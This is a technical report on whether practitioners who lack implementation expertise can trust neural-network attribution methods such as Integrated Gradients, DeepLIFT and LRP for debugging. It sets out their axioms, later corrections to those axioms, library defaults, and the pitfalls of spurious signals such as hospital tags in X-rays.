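# Can practitioners without implementation expertise trust deep network explanations for debugging?

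## What attribution methods compute and what debugging asks of them

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one of its predictions and scores each input feature by how much it contributed to that prediction. For an image classifier the features are pixels; for a credit model they might be income and age. Developers use the scores to look for faults, hoping to see when a network has bad reasons for an answer. Attribution methods are a type of post hoc explanation, which people compute from a model after its training, as opposed to models simple enough to read directly. Researchers disagree about who can safely use them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued for a method that needs no changes to the network, so that even novices could apply it. Others defend methods that alter the network's internal computations, and a third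 group doubts that anyone should rely on post hoc explanations at all.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who works on networks that detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She receives a finished ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with fifty layers, which a hospital is about to deploy. She has to decide whether it is fit for use, but nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital tag that appears in the X-rays. The tag is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task.

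Although this case is hypothetical, the danger is real, and ordinary accuracy tests can hide it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on these two sets combined. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing.) A network could also identify the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

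Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training data from two hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A developer with data from only the two training hospitals would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

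Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular mark can test this directly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the markers that label the left or right side of the body between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. This changed the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The engineer could do the same with her hospital tag, but she would have to suspect the tag first, and she turns to an attribution method to learn what to suspect.

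### Networks, gradients and baselines

A network is a function F that turns a list of numbers, such as pixel values, into a score for each possible answer. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes it through a nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters.

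The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input feature. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient in a backward pass, using the chain rule to multiply local slopes together layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same pass to adjust the weights, so every deep learning library implements it.

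Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. They justify using one by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For images, developers usually arrange the numbers in the shape of the picture and colour them to make a heat map. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks features that raise the model's output score and blue marks features that lower it.

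An example from Ancona and colleagues shows why a gradient and a contribution differ. A linear model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds more in the second. But if the person puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000 relative to a baseline of nothing invested, which reverses the order of importance. Both rankings are correct, but a developer who does not know which one a heat map displays can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

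For a linear model, multiplying each feature's value by its slope gives that feature's contribution to the output. For a network it may not, because the slopes change with the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-unit example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The slope at the input is therefore zero, and slope times value gives no credit to the only feature.

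### The families of methods

Gradient-only methods use just the network's ordinary gradients. The simplest displays the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input (50 in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues). Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Instrumented methods replace or intercept the network's internal computations, usually the backward pass. At a ReLU, the ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replace the slope at each nonlinearity with a ratio. This can take little code; Ancona and colleagues print a five-line function that produces one version of LRP by overriding the gradient in the TensorFlow library. In other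 libraries, practitioners usually use a hook, which is code attached to a layer that reads or changes what passes through it.

Perturbation methods don't use gradients. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey patch and measures how much the network's output score falls. Ancona and colleagues found that the results depended on the size of the patch, and that the main subject stood out only with larger patches. They also note that perturbation methods can take hours on one image. LIME and KernelSHAP run the network on many altered copies of the input, fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs, and take the attribution scores from the surrogate. KernelSHAP's scores approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players.

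Concept-based methods and training-example ranking also produce post hoc explanations, but these are not attributions. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". The user collects images that contain the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other images by their values in a hidden layer. TCAV then checks whether moving those values toward the concept side of the classifier's boundary raises the class score. Influence functions, the best-known form of training-example ranking, estimate how much the error on one test image would change if a given training image counted for more or less during training, and rank the training images by that estimate.

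The families differ a good deal in what they ask of the person using them.

| Family | Examples | What the user has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-only | input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | the output to explain; a baseline or noise level where the method uses one |
| Instrumented | guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP | the same choices as the method requires, plus access to the layers and a rule that suits each of them |
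| Perturbation or surrogate | occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | many runs of the network; a choice of what replaces a missing feature |
| Concept-based | TCAV | a concept worth testing and a set of examples of it |
| Training-example ranking | influence functions | the training data; a test input worth asking about |

These demands can be heavy. To apply TCAV to hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept, annotated by a board-certified radiologist. Even the lighter demands involve judgement. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace the differences among methods to a few choices, including the baseline, the path from baseline to input and how the input is altered. The baseline alone could be all zeros, the average input, a sample of training data or a blurred copy of the image. A user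 who accepts a library's defaults makes these choices without being aware of them.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) also counts a language model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, as a post hoc explanation. This report excludes it because it covers only explanations that a separate procedure computes from the network. The model writes its chain of thought as additional output, and developers have no formula for checking whether the software computed it correctly.

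### What can be wrong with a model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they arise. Some come from the training data: wrong labels, or a spurious signal, as when every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky and the network learns to rely on the sky. Others are in the model's parameters, as when a bug in the code accidentally resets some of the weights to their untrained values. The rest come from the input at test time, when new data differ from the training data or are preprocessed differently. A likely example of this last type comes from Mount Sinai, where Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department stored X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A network trained only on the ward images would have had no training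 on inverted ones.

An explanation has to reveal each fault in a different way. For the hospital tag, the heat map should be bright on the tag. A wrong label leaves no mark in the image to highlight, so the explanation would have to look odd in some other way. For reset weights, the map has to change when the weights do. One method may not be good at all of these, and in 2020 Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods against each fault.

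The work is slow. Adebayo and colleagues describe a developer who looks at heat maps one input at a time and forms a hypothesis about the network. To catch the tag, she must notice either that it dominates the map when an image contains it or that something looks wrong when an image doesn't. She must also request the map for the class that the tag pushes the network towards, such as "severe arthritis".

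### Four places where a session can go wrong

Suppose the engineer's heat map appears to highlight the hospital tag. The model may rely on the tag, which is the kind of fault she is looking for. The method may give high scores to conspicuous marks whether or not the network uses them, producing a false alarm, an explanation that indicates a fault the model does not have. The code may have a bug, such as a hook that missed a layer or an image scaled incorrectly, so that the numbers on her screen are not the ones the method defines. Or she may misread a faint, scattered map, seeing the tag in it because a colleague mentioned tags last week. A map that is dark over the tag could likewise be due to the model, the method, the code or her reading of it.

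Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in 2017. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the input, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Axioms constrain the method, but they don't rule out mistakes in the code or in how someone reads the results. Later sections discuss the method, the code and the reader in that order.

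### Who lacks implementation expertise

In this report, a practitioner is someone who builds, checks or deploys models but could not write or repair the explanation method, though they may be an expert in something else. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguished model builders, mostly data scientists and engineers, from "model breakers", who know the model's subject area well enough to tell when it misbehaves but may know little about machine learning. They also described model consumers, such as physicians who act on a prediction.

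Three kinds of practitioner matter most for debugging. The first is the data scientist who calls an attribution method from a library, as the engineer with the knee X-rays probably does. The second is the domain expert, such as a radiologist, who can say whether a bright region makes medical sense. The third is the tester, who decides whether a product may ship. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked their subjects to act as quality assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Some users write no code. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) put KernelSHAP and two other methods behind a graphical interface and tested it with ten novices and ten experts. The novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably than the experts did, but in so small a group the difference was not statistically significant. The study measured task completion,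 satisfaction and trust, but not whether anyone found a fault.

For their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues wrote every attribution method from scratch and compared the output with that of Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework. Practitioners without implementation expertise can't make this comparison, so they have to rely on the library's output.

The surveys are small, but they suggest that this is a common position. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. Just over half chose their method for ease of implementation or documentation, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Three quarters still found explanations at least moderately helpful, although the survey may have attracted people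 who already liked them. The 15 specialists in language processing interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) were less positive. Eight mentioned SHAP-based methods, seven LIME and six gradient-based ones, but only four said that their methods met their goals. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave him very different results on each run. He could at least see that something was wrong, which he could not have done if the method had returned the same wrong answer every time.

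## The case for methods a novice can apply

Practitioners who cannot check the code of an attribution method need one that leaves little room for error. Sundararajan and colleagues offered Integrated Gradients as such a method. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experiments cannot separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.
2. Axioms, which are properties that every attribution method ought to have, can rule out the misbehaving method.
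3. Integrated Gradients uses only ordinary gradients and satisfies the axioms.
4. It needs no changes to the network, so even novices can apply it.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proves only that Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms, and other authors later had to repair part of that proof. The formula makes clear that the network needs no changes. The paper's claims about experiments, novices and which axioms matter are assertions. It includes no study of novices, and its authors apply the method themselves in the demonstrations.

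### Why they gave up on experiments

One common test scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls. A large fall suggests that the method found pixels that matter. But the scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could lower the score. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. But a network may actually use the surroundings. In one of the paper's pictures, a cabbage butterfly sits on a leaf, and Integrated Gradients highlights pixels on the leaf too. The box test would count this against the method even if the network does rely on leaves.

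These are good objections to two tests, but they don't rule out a better one that Sundararajan and colleagues did not think of. The obvious candidate is to plant a defect in a model, because the researcher then knows what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo and colleagues later built their experiments on this idea.

Relying on axioms instead is also a worry, because a set of axioms might be incomplete, as Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) objected in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. A method can satisfy every axiom in the set and still lack a property that nobody thought to include.

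### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues treat two axioms as fundamental. One of them, Sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this in the one-unit example from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at the input. Guided backpropagation also violates it in a small network from the paper's appendix, where the output falls as one feature rises. Because guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients, it always gives that feature zero attribution.

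The other fundamental axiom, Implementation Invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd to attribute identical behaviour to different features. Ordinary gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same slope however a network splits its calculation into intermediate steps. DeepLIFT and LRP replace slopes with ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues say the chain rule does not generally hold for these ratios, and they give a pair of equivalent networks on which both methods violate the axiom.

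The paper adds four more axioms to narrow the choice:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This matters most when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy, which the paper calls Sensitivity(b): a feature that never affects the output receives zero.
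- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

All of these sound reasonable, but no theorem can prove that an attribution method should have them. Whether it should is a judgement about what people want from an explanation.

### The formula, and how to tell when the sum is too coarse

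Integrated Gradients avoids the problem with flat regions by averaging slopes over the whole way from the baseline to the input. For feature i it is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the position on the straight line between them, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the image at increasing brightness. The integral is the average slope for feature i over these copies, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

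In the one-unit example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 until x reaches 1, then 0, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output. The plain gradient at the input is 0.

Real networks also flatten out. A TensorFlow tutorial applies the method to a photograph of a fireboat, using the Inception V1 image classifier. As the picture brightens, the probability of "fireboat" levels off near 40% at about α = 0.6. The slopes at full brightness therefore give little indication of which pixels raised the probability.

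Software can't usually compute the integral exactly, so it takes m evenly spaced points on the line and averages their gradients:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ [∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

This is a short loop around the library's gradient function. Too few steps give a wrong answer, as the one-unit example shows. The example's function has a kink at x = 1, where the slope is undefined; the figures below take it as 0, the usual software convention.

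| Steps (m) | Points where the slope is 1 | Attribution | Completeness gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A user can see the error by computing the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the network's output from the baseline to the input. The user only has to run the network on both and compare the numbers. This takes no knowledge of the network's layers, which is probably the best argument for giving the method to a novice, although a later section discusses mistakes that the check misses.

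Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. They tell developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. The check is necessary even inside the recommended range, since 20 steps leave a 10% gap in the example above. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

The original proof that the exact integral satisfies Completeness had a repairable flaw. It relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change. The original paper assumed only that the network is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the sum is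 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved the result for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which covers common deep networks.

They also had to assume that the slopes exist along almost all of the path. This can fail even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the path, so the slopes are undefined throughout and Integrated Gradients has no value. A library would still return numbers, because its gradient function follows some convention for ties.

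### Whether the axioms leave only one method

Satisfying the axioms means less because other paths from the baseline to the input, besides the straight line, also satisfy them and give different attributions. Lerma and Lucas use the function x₁·x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), so the features share an output of 1. Along the straight line, each feature receives 0.5. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, x₁ receives 0, because changing it has no effect while x₂ is 0, and x₂ receives 1. Both divisions satisfy Completeness. A developer could not learn from either one that the output needs both features at once, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

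Sundararajan and colleagues used "path method" for any method that adds up gradients along such a path. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy Implementation Invariance, Dummy, Linearity and Completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies Symmetry. For the first claim, they cited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, the problem of dividing the bill for a joint project among its participants. The cost corresponds to the network's output, and each participant's demand to a feature.

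Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to networks. In Friedman's setting, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share of the bill is negative. A network's score can fall when a feature increases, so its attributions must sometimes be negative. Allowing negative values also allows paths that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues found such a path that satisfies all four axioms but gives a negative attribution for a function that never decreases. The paths in Friedman's theorem are monotone (no feature ever reverses direction), and no average of monotone paths could produce that result, so the claim is false as they interpret it.

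Lundstrom and colleagues repaired it with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values. For smooth networks, a method satisfies this axiom along with Completeness, Linearity and Dummy exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. They extended the result to networks with ReLU units, under conditions on where the paths meet the network's kinks, but left open whether the original four axioms alone allow anything other than path methods of some sort.

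The claim about Symmetry also failed. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it never violates the axiom. They admitted the example was artificial and saw no reason to use it instead of a straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) provides a practical example. It adapts the path to reduce noise in the attributions, and its appendix contains a proof that the result preserves symmetry.

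Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients. One set, for methods that follow a single monotone path, combines Symmetry with the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves attributions unchanged. The units requirement forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. Symmetry makes the path straight when every feature goes from 0 to 1, so the path must be straight for all other inputs and baselines too.

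Another set of axioms starts from how credit should be divided between features in simple products. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, because x₁ appears a hundred times in the product and x₂ once, while Shapley values give each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients division fairer, but they doubt there is "a single best attribution method". In their view, the extra axioms indicate when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

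The corrections don't undermine the evidence that Integrated Gradients satisfies the original axioms, but they weaken the argument that practitioners should use it because no other method is adequate. The 2017 paper already contained a reason for doubt. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". A developer who sees zero credit for x₂ might conclude that the feature is irrelevant, although setting it to zero would reduce the output to zero.

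The axioms also do not cover stability. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous on networks with ReLU units, so there may be no fixed limit on how much the attributions change relative to a small change in the input. Two nearly identical X-rays could in principle get quite different heat maps, even if every calculation is correct.

### The cost compared with Shapley values

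Shapley values are also an average over monotone paths. Each path switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and the method averages over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100 by 100 pixel image, which has 10,000 features. These can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and trying just one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 calls.

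Software for Shapley values therefore samples some of the orders. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* uses 25 by default and evaluates one altered input at a time, which comes to about 250,000 runs of the network on the same image. Integrated Gradients needs one forward and one backward pass per step, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, so a typical 50 steps take 50 of each. Treating patches of pixels as single features greatly reduces the number of runs for Shapley values but gives a coarser map. For a credit model with ten features, 25 orders take only about 250 runs, so the amount of computation is hardly a reason to prefer one method over the other.

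Sundararajan and colleagues also speculated that Shapley sampling could produce artefacts, because switching pixels one by one creates mixtures of image and baseline that the network never saw in training. This is plausible, but Integrated Gradients has a milder version of the same problem, because the dimmed copies of a photograph it uses may also be unfamiliar to the network.

### What a user has to do now

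The method's developers published code for it soon after proposing it. Their repository, *Integrated Gradients* (Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues), includes a how-to document and a notebook for an image classifier, and lists debugging as one of the method's uses. A user can try the example by running all the notebook's cells. To apply the method to another network, the user has to write the loop over gradients for it or call a library that already contains one.

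The TensorFlow tutorial builds the method from a few short functions. Its defaults are a black baseline, 50 steps and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. It uses 240 steps for the fireboat and 55 for a picture of a giant panda, and warns that an accurate result can take thousands. The completeness check is meant to help a novice choose the number of steps, but the tutorial's worked example checks only that the attributions have the same dimensions as the image. The tutorial refers readers to further material for code that tests the number of steps.

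The tutorial does show how a heat map can lead to a useful question. The map for the fireboat is brighter on the water cannons and jets than on the boat itself. A developer might then ask how the classifier would handle a fireboat that isn't spraying water, and could test that with a few more photographs.

Its general advice is less safe for a novice. It suggests that if the highlighted features don't match the user's intuition, the model or the dataset may have a bug, or the model may be overfitted. That is true, but too few steps could also produce a strange map. The plotting code also makes the map easier to misread. It adds up absolute values across the colour channels, so a pixel that lowered the probability looks the same as one that raised it, and nobody can check the sum from the picture.

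With Captum, a user doesn't have to write the loop. Captum's *Introduction* presents the library as an easy way for researchers and developers to understand which features contribute to an output. In the quick-start example, one line sets up the method and another returns both the attributions and the completeness gap, called the convergence delta in Captum. The gap is smaller than one millionth, though the example uses a toy model with three input features.

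By default, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 steps and does not report the gap, so a user who leaves the settings alone does not see it. If the user gives no baseline, Captum uses zero, which may or may not represent an absence of information. A later section discusses that choice. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the page from which people download Captum, explains that the gap measures the approximation error and suggests using more steps if it is large. This advice is sound and easy to follow, but only for someone who knows to ask for the gap.

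Libraries also differ in how they place and weight the steps. Captum defaults to Gauss–Legendre integration, which spaces the steps unevenly and weights them unequally. An example from Seldon for its Alibi library uses the same rule, also with 50 steps. On the one-unit function from earlier, 50 steps give 0.96 with the original paper's sum, 0.98 with the TensorFlow tutorial's rule and exactly 1 with Gauss–Legendre. The last result is exact only because the kink lies exactly halfway along the path. Two developers with the same network and the same number of steps can therefore get slightly different attributions even if neither makes a mistake.

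All this supports the claim that novices can run Integrated Gradients. The code is short, it works on any network that has gradients, and the user supplies little more than an input, a class and a baseline. The 2017 paper did not test whether novices run it correctly, and the defaults in today's libraries make it easy to skip the one check recommended in the paper.

### Improved versions ask more of the user

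Many researchers accept that the method is simple but are unhappy with its output. Goh and colleagues found that its heat maps for ImageNet photographs were noisy and therefore hard to read. They also doubted that a suitable baseline exists for every input. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, needs no fixed baseline. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting attributions.

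In tests on two image classifiers, SmoothTaylor produced smoother maps and was better at finding regions whose removal lowered the score. The tests removed regions by replacing patches of the image with random pixels, a kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted, so the comparison will not persuade everyone. SmoothTaylor also satisfies Completeness only loosely, and the user has to choose the strength of the noise, because too little leaves the map grainy.

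Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, identified a different problem, which they call shadows. They used functions of two features, which can be plotted in full, and moved a small bump in the output around a circle while measuring the attribution at a fixed point that was always far from the bump. The attributions from Integrated Gradients changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. The method had computed its integral correctly, but the result partly reflected how the function behaves at inputs quite unlike the one being examined. A developer with an X-ray cannot see such a bump, because nobody can plot a function of thousands of pixels.

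Their variant, Reveal-IG, starts from heavy random noise and gradually concentrates it around the actual input, averaging the network's output over the noisy samples at each stage. This weakened the shadows but did not remove them. Murphy and Shrestha compared it with several other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test they removed random groups of pixels and checked whether each group's total attribution predicted the change in the network's score. On a ResNet-50, the correlation was about 0.02 out of a possible 1 for plain Integrated Gradients and much higher for Reveal-IG. The low correlation is consistent with Completeness, which fixes the sum over all the pixels but not the sum over any particular group. An engineer who suspects a hospital tag needs the sum over a particular group, the tag's pixels. However, removing pixels creates unnatural images, so the original objection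 to such tests applies here too.

Reveal-IG is harder for a novice to use. Murphy and Shrestha used 50 steps with 10 random samples at each, and a user must also decide what kind of noise to add and how much should remain at the end. Completeness still holds, but for the network's average output over noisy inputs, so the attributions need not add up to the difference between two ordinary predictions. To check the sum, a user must first estimate the noisy averages at both ends of the path.

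## The case for methods that modify the backward pass

Instrumented methods change the backward pass, whereas SmoothTaylor and Reveal-IG reduce noise by running the network many more times. Their defenders point out that raw gradients are noisy in large networks and vanish where the output has levelled off. One modified pass also takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, while Integrated Gradients needs many passes. Developers can also fit the rules to each kind of layer, which *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes as essential for good results.

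### How the backward pass changes

DeepLIFT compares a run of the network on the baseline with a run on the input:

1. Run the network on the baseline and record the value at every unit.
2. Run it on the input and record the values again.
3. At each nonlinearity, divide the change in output by the change in input. This ratio is the multiplier.
4. Work back from the network's output as in an ordinary backward pass, with multipliers in place of slopes.
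5. Multiply the result for each feature by the distance from its baseline value to its input value.

If a nonlinearity f receives z̄ in the baseline run and z in the input run, its multiplier is

m = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

In the earlier one-unit example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs cancel, and multiplying 0.5 by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the full change in the output to x in one backward pass.

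This version of DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) presents it as an approximation to Shapley values that is exact at each nonlinearity taken alone and treats everything else as linear. The resulting attributions sum correctly and take about as much computation as a backward pass. The paper's own method, DeepSHAP, extends the idea to combinations of models, such as a neural network that feeds a decision tree, where plain Integrated Gradients has no gradient to follow. For a fixed set of baselines, DeepSHAP also returns the same answer every time, unlike the LIME results that kept changing for the data scientist. But it handles baselines one at a time and averages the results, so with the 1,000 baselines used in the paper's experiments, it needs more passes than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and one baseline.

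LRP divides up the output score itself. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score and passes it to the units in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. The process repeats until it reaches the input. In the basic version, unit i receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ / (sⱼ + ε·sign(sⱼ)) ] × rⱼ, where sⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, zⱼᵢ is the value of unit i times the weight that connects it to j, and bⱼ is the bias, a constant that j adds to its sum. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 1, no bias and two contributions, 3 and −2.99. Without ε, the two lower units would receive 300 and −299. With ε = 0.25, they receive about 11.5 and −11.5. These values are less extreme, but they add up to only 0.04, so nearly all of the relevance is lost.

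The basic rule does not deal with noisy gradients. Ancona and colleagues proved that it equals the gradient times the input when ε is negligible and every nonlinearity is a ReLU. They also found that the rule fails to produce meaningful attributions with some other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, whose output is not zero when its input is zero. For these functions, the ratio of output to input can become enormous when the input is close to zero.

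LRP's better-looking maps come from rules other than the basic one. One of these, the γ-rule, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. At γ = 0 it is the same as the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less, and in the limit only positive contributions count.

Guided backpropagation is simpler, since it changes the backward pass only by blocking negative gradients at each ReLU. This leaves the parts of the image where the network detected the class but removes the evidence against the class, which a developer needs to find out why a score is low. There is also evidence, discussed in a later section, that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers.

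### What instrumentation involves

Zennit, the PyTorch library that Anders and colleagues describe, shows what these methods require in practice. It attaches hooks to a network's layers. When the user requests a gradient, the hooks replace parts of the calculation, so PyTorch returns the LRP attributions instead. Zennit then removes the hooks.

Each layer needs a rule, and Anders and colleagues call assigning these rules the biggest challenge in implementing such methods. Zennit assigns them with a composite, a table that maps layer types to rules. One ready-made composite uses the basic rule for fully connected layers, the γ-rule for convolutional layers and a third rule for the first convolutional layer. The third rule requires the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which depend on how the user has scaled the images.

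Some networks also need rewriting before the rules make sense. The usual reason is batch normalization, a step that standardizes a unit's values during training. In a finished model it is just a fixed scaling and shift, so it can be folded into the layer before it. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the new weights and bias:

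w_new = c·w and b_new = c·(b − μ) + β, where c = γ_BN / √(σ² + ε)

Here w and b are the old weights and bias, μ and σ² are the mean and variance stored during training, γ_BN and β are the learned scale and shift, and this ε is another small constant for numerical stability. The network's output stays the same. In Zennit, the code that makes such changes is called a canonizer.

A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − 3x₂ and batch normalization then multiplies the result by −1. For an input of (1, 1), the layer gives −2 and the final value is 2. If LRP treats these as separate steps and counts only positive contributions, all the relevance passes through the normalization step, because only one value enters it. In the layer below, x₁ made the only positive contribution, so it receives all the relevance. After merging, the layer computes 3x₂ − x₁, so x₂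 makes the only positive contribution and receives all the relevance instead. The second result is more sensible because x₁ lowers the final value.

Merging normalization into a neighbouring layer is easy in VGG and ResNet classifiers, where it directly follows a linear layer. In a DenseNet, a classifier whose blocks feed many later blocks, normalization comes before a ReLU, and there is no single neighbouring layer to merge it into. Pahde and colleagues had to replace the ReLU with one that has a different threshold so that they could move the normalization after it and merge it into the following layer. A practitioner without implementation expertise could not be expected to work this out.

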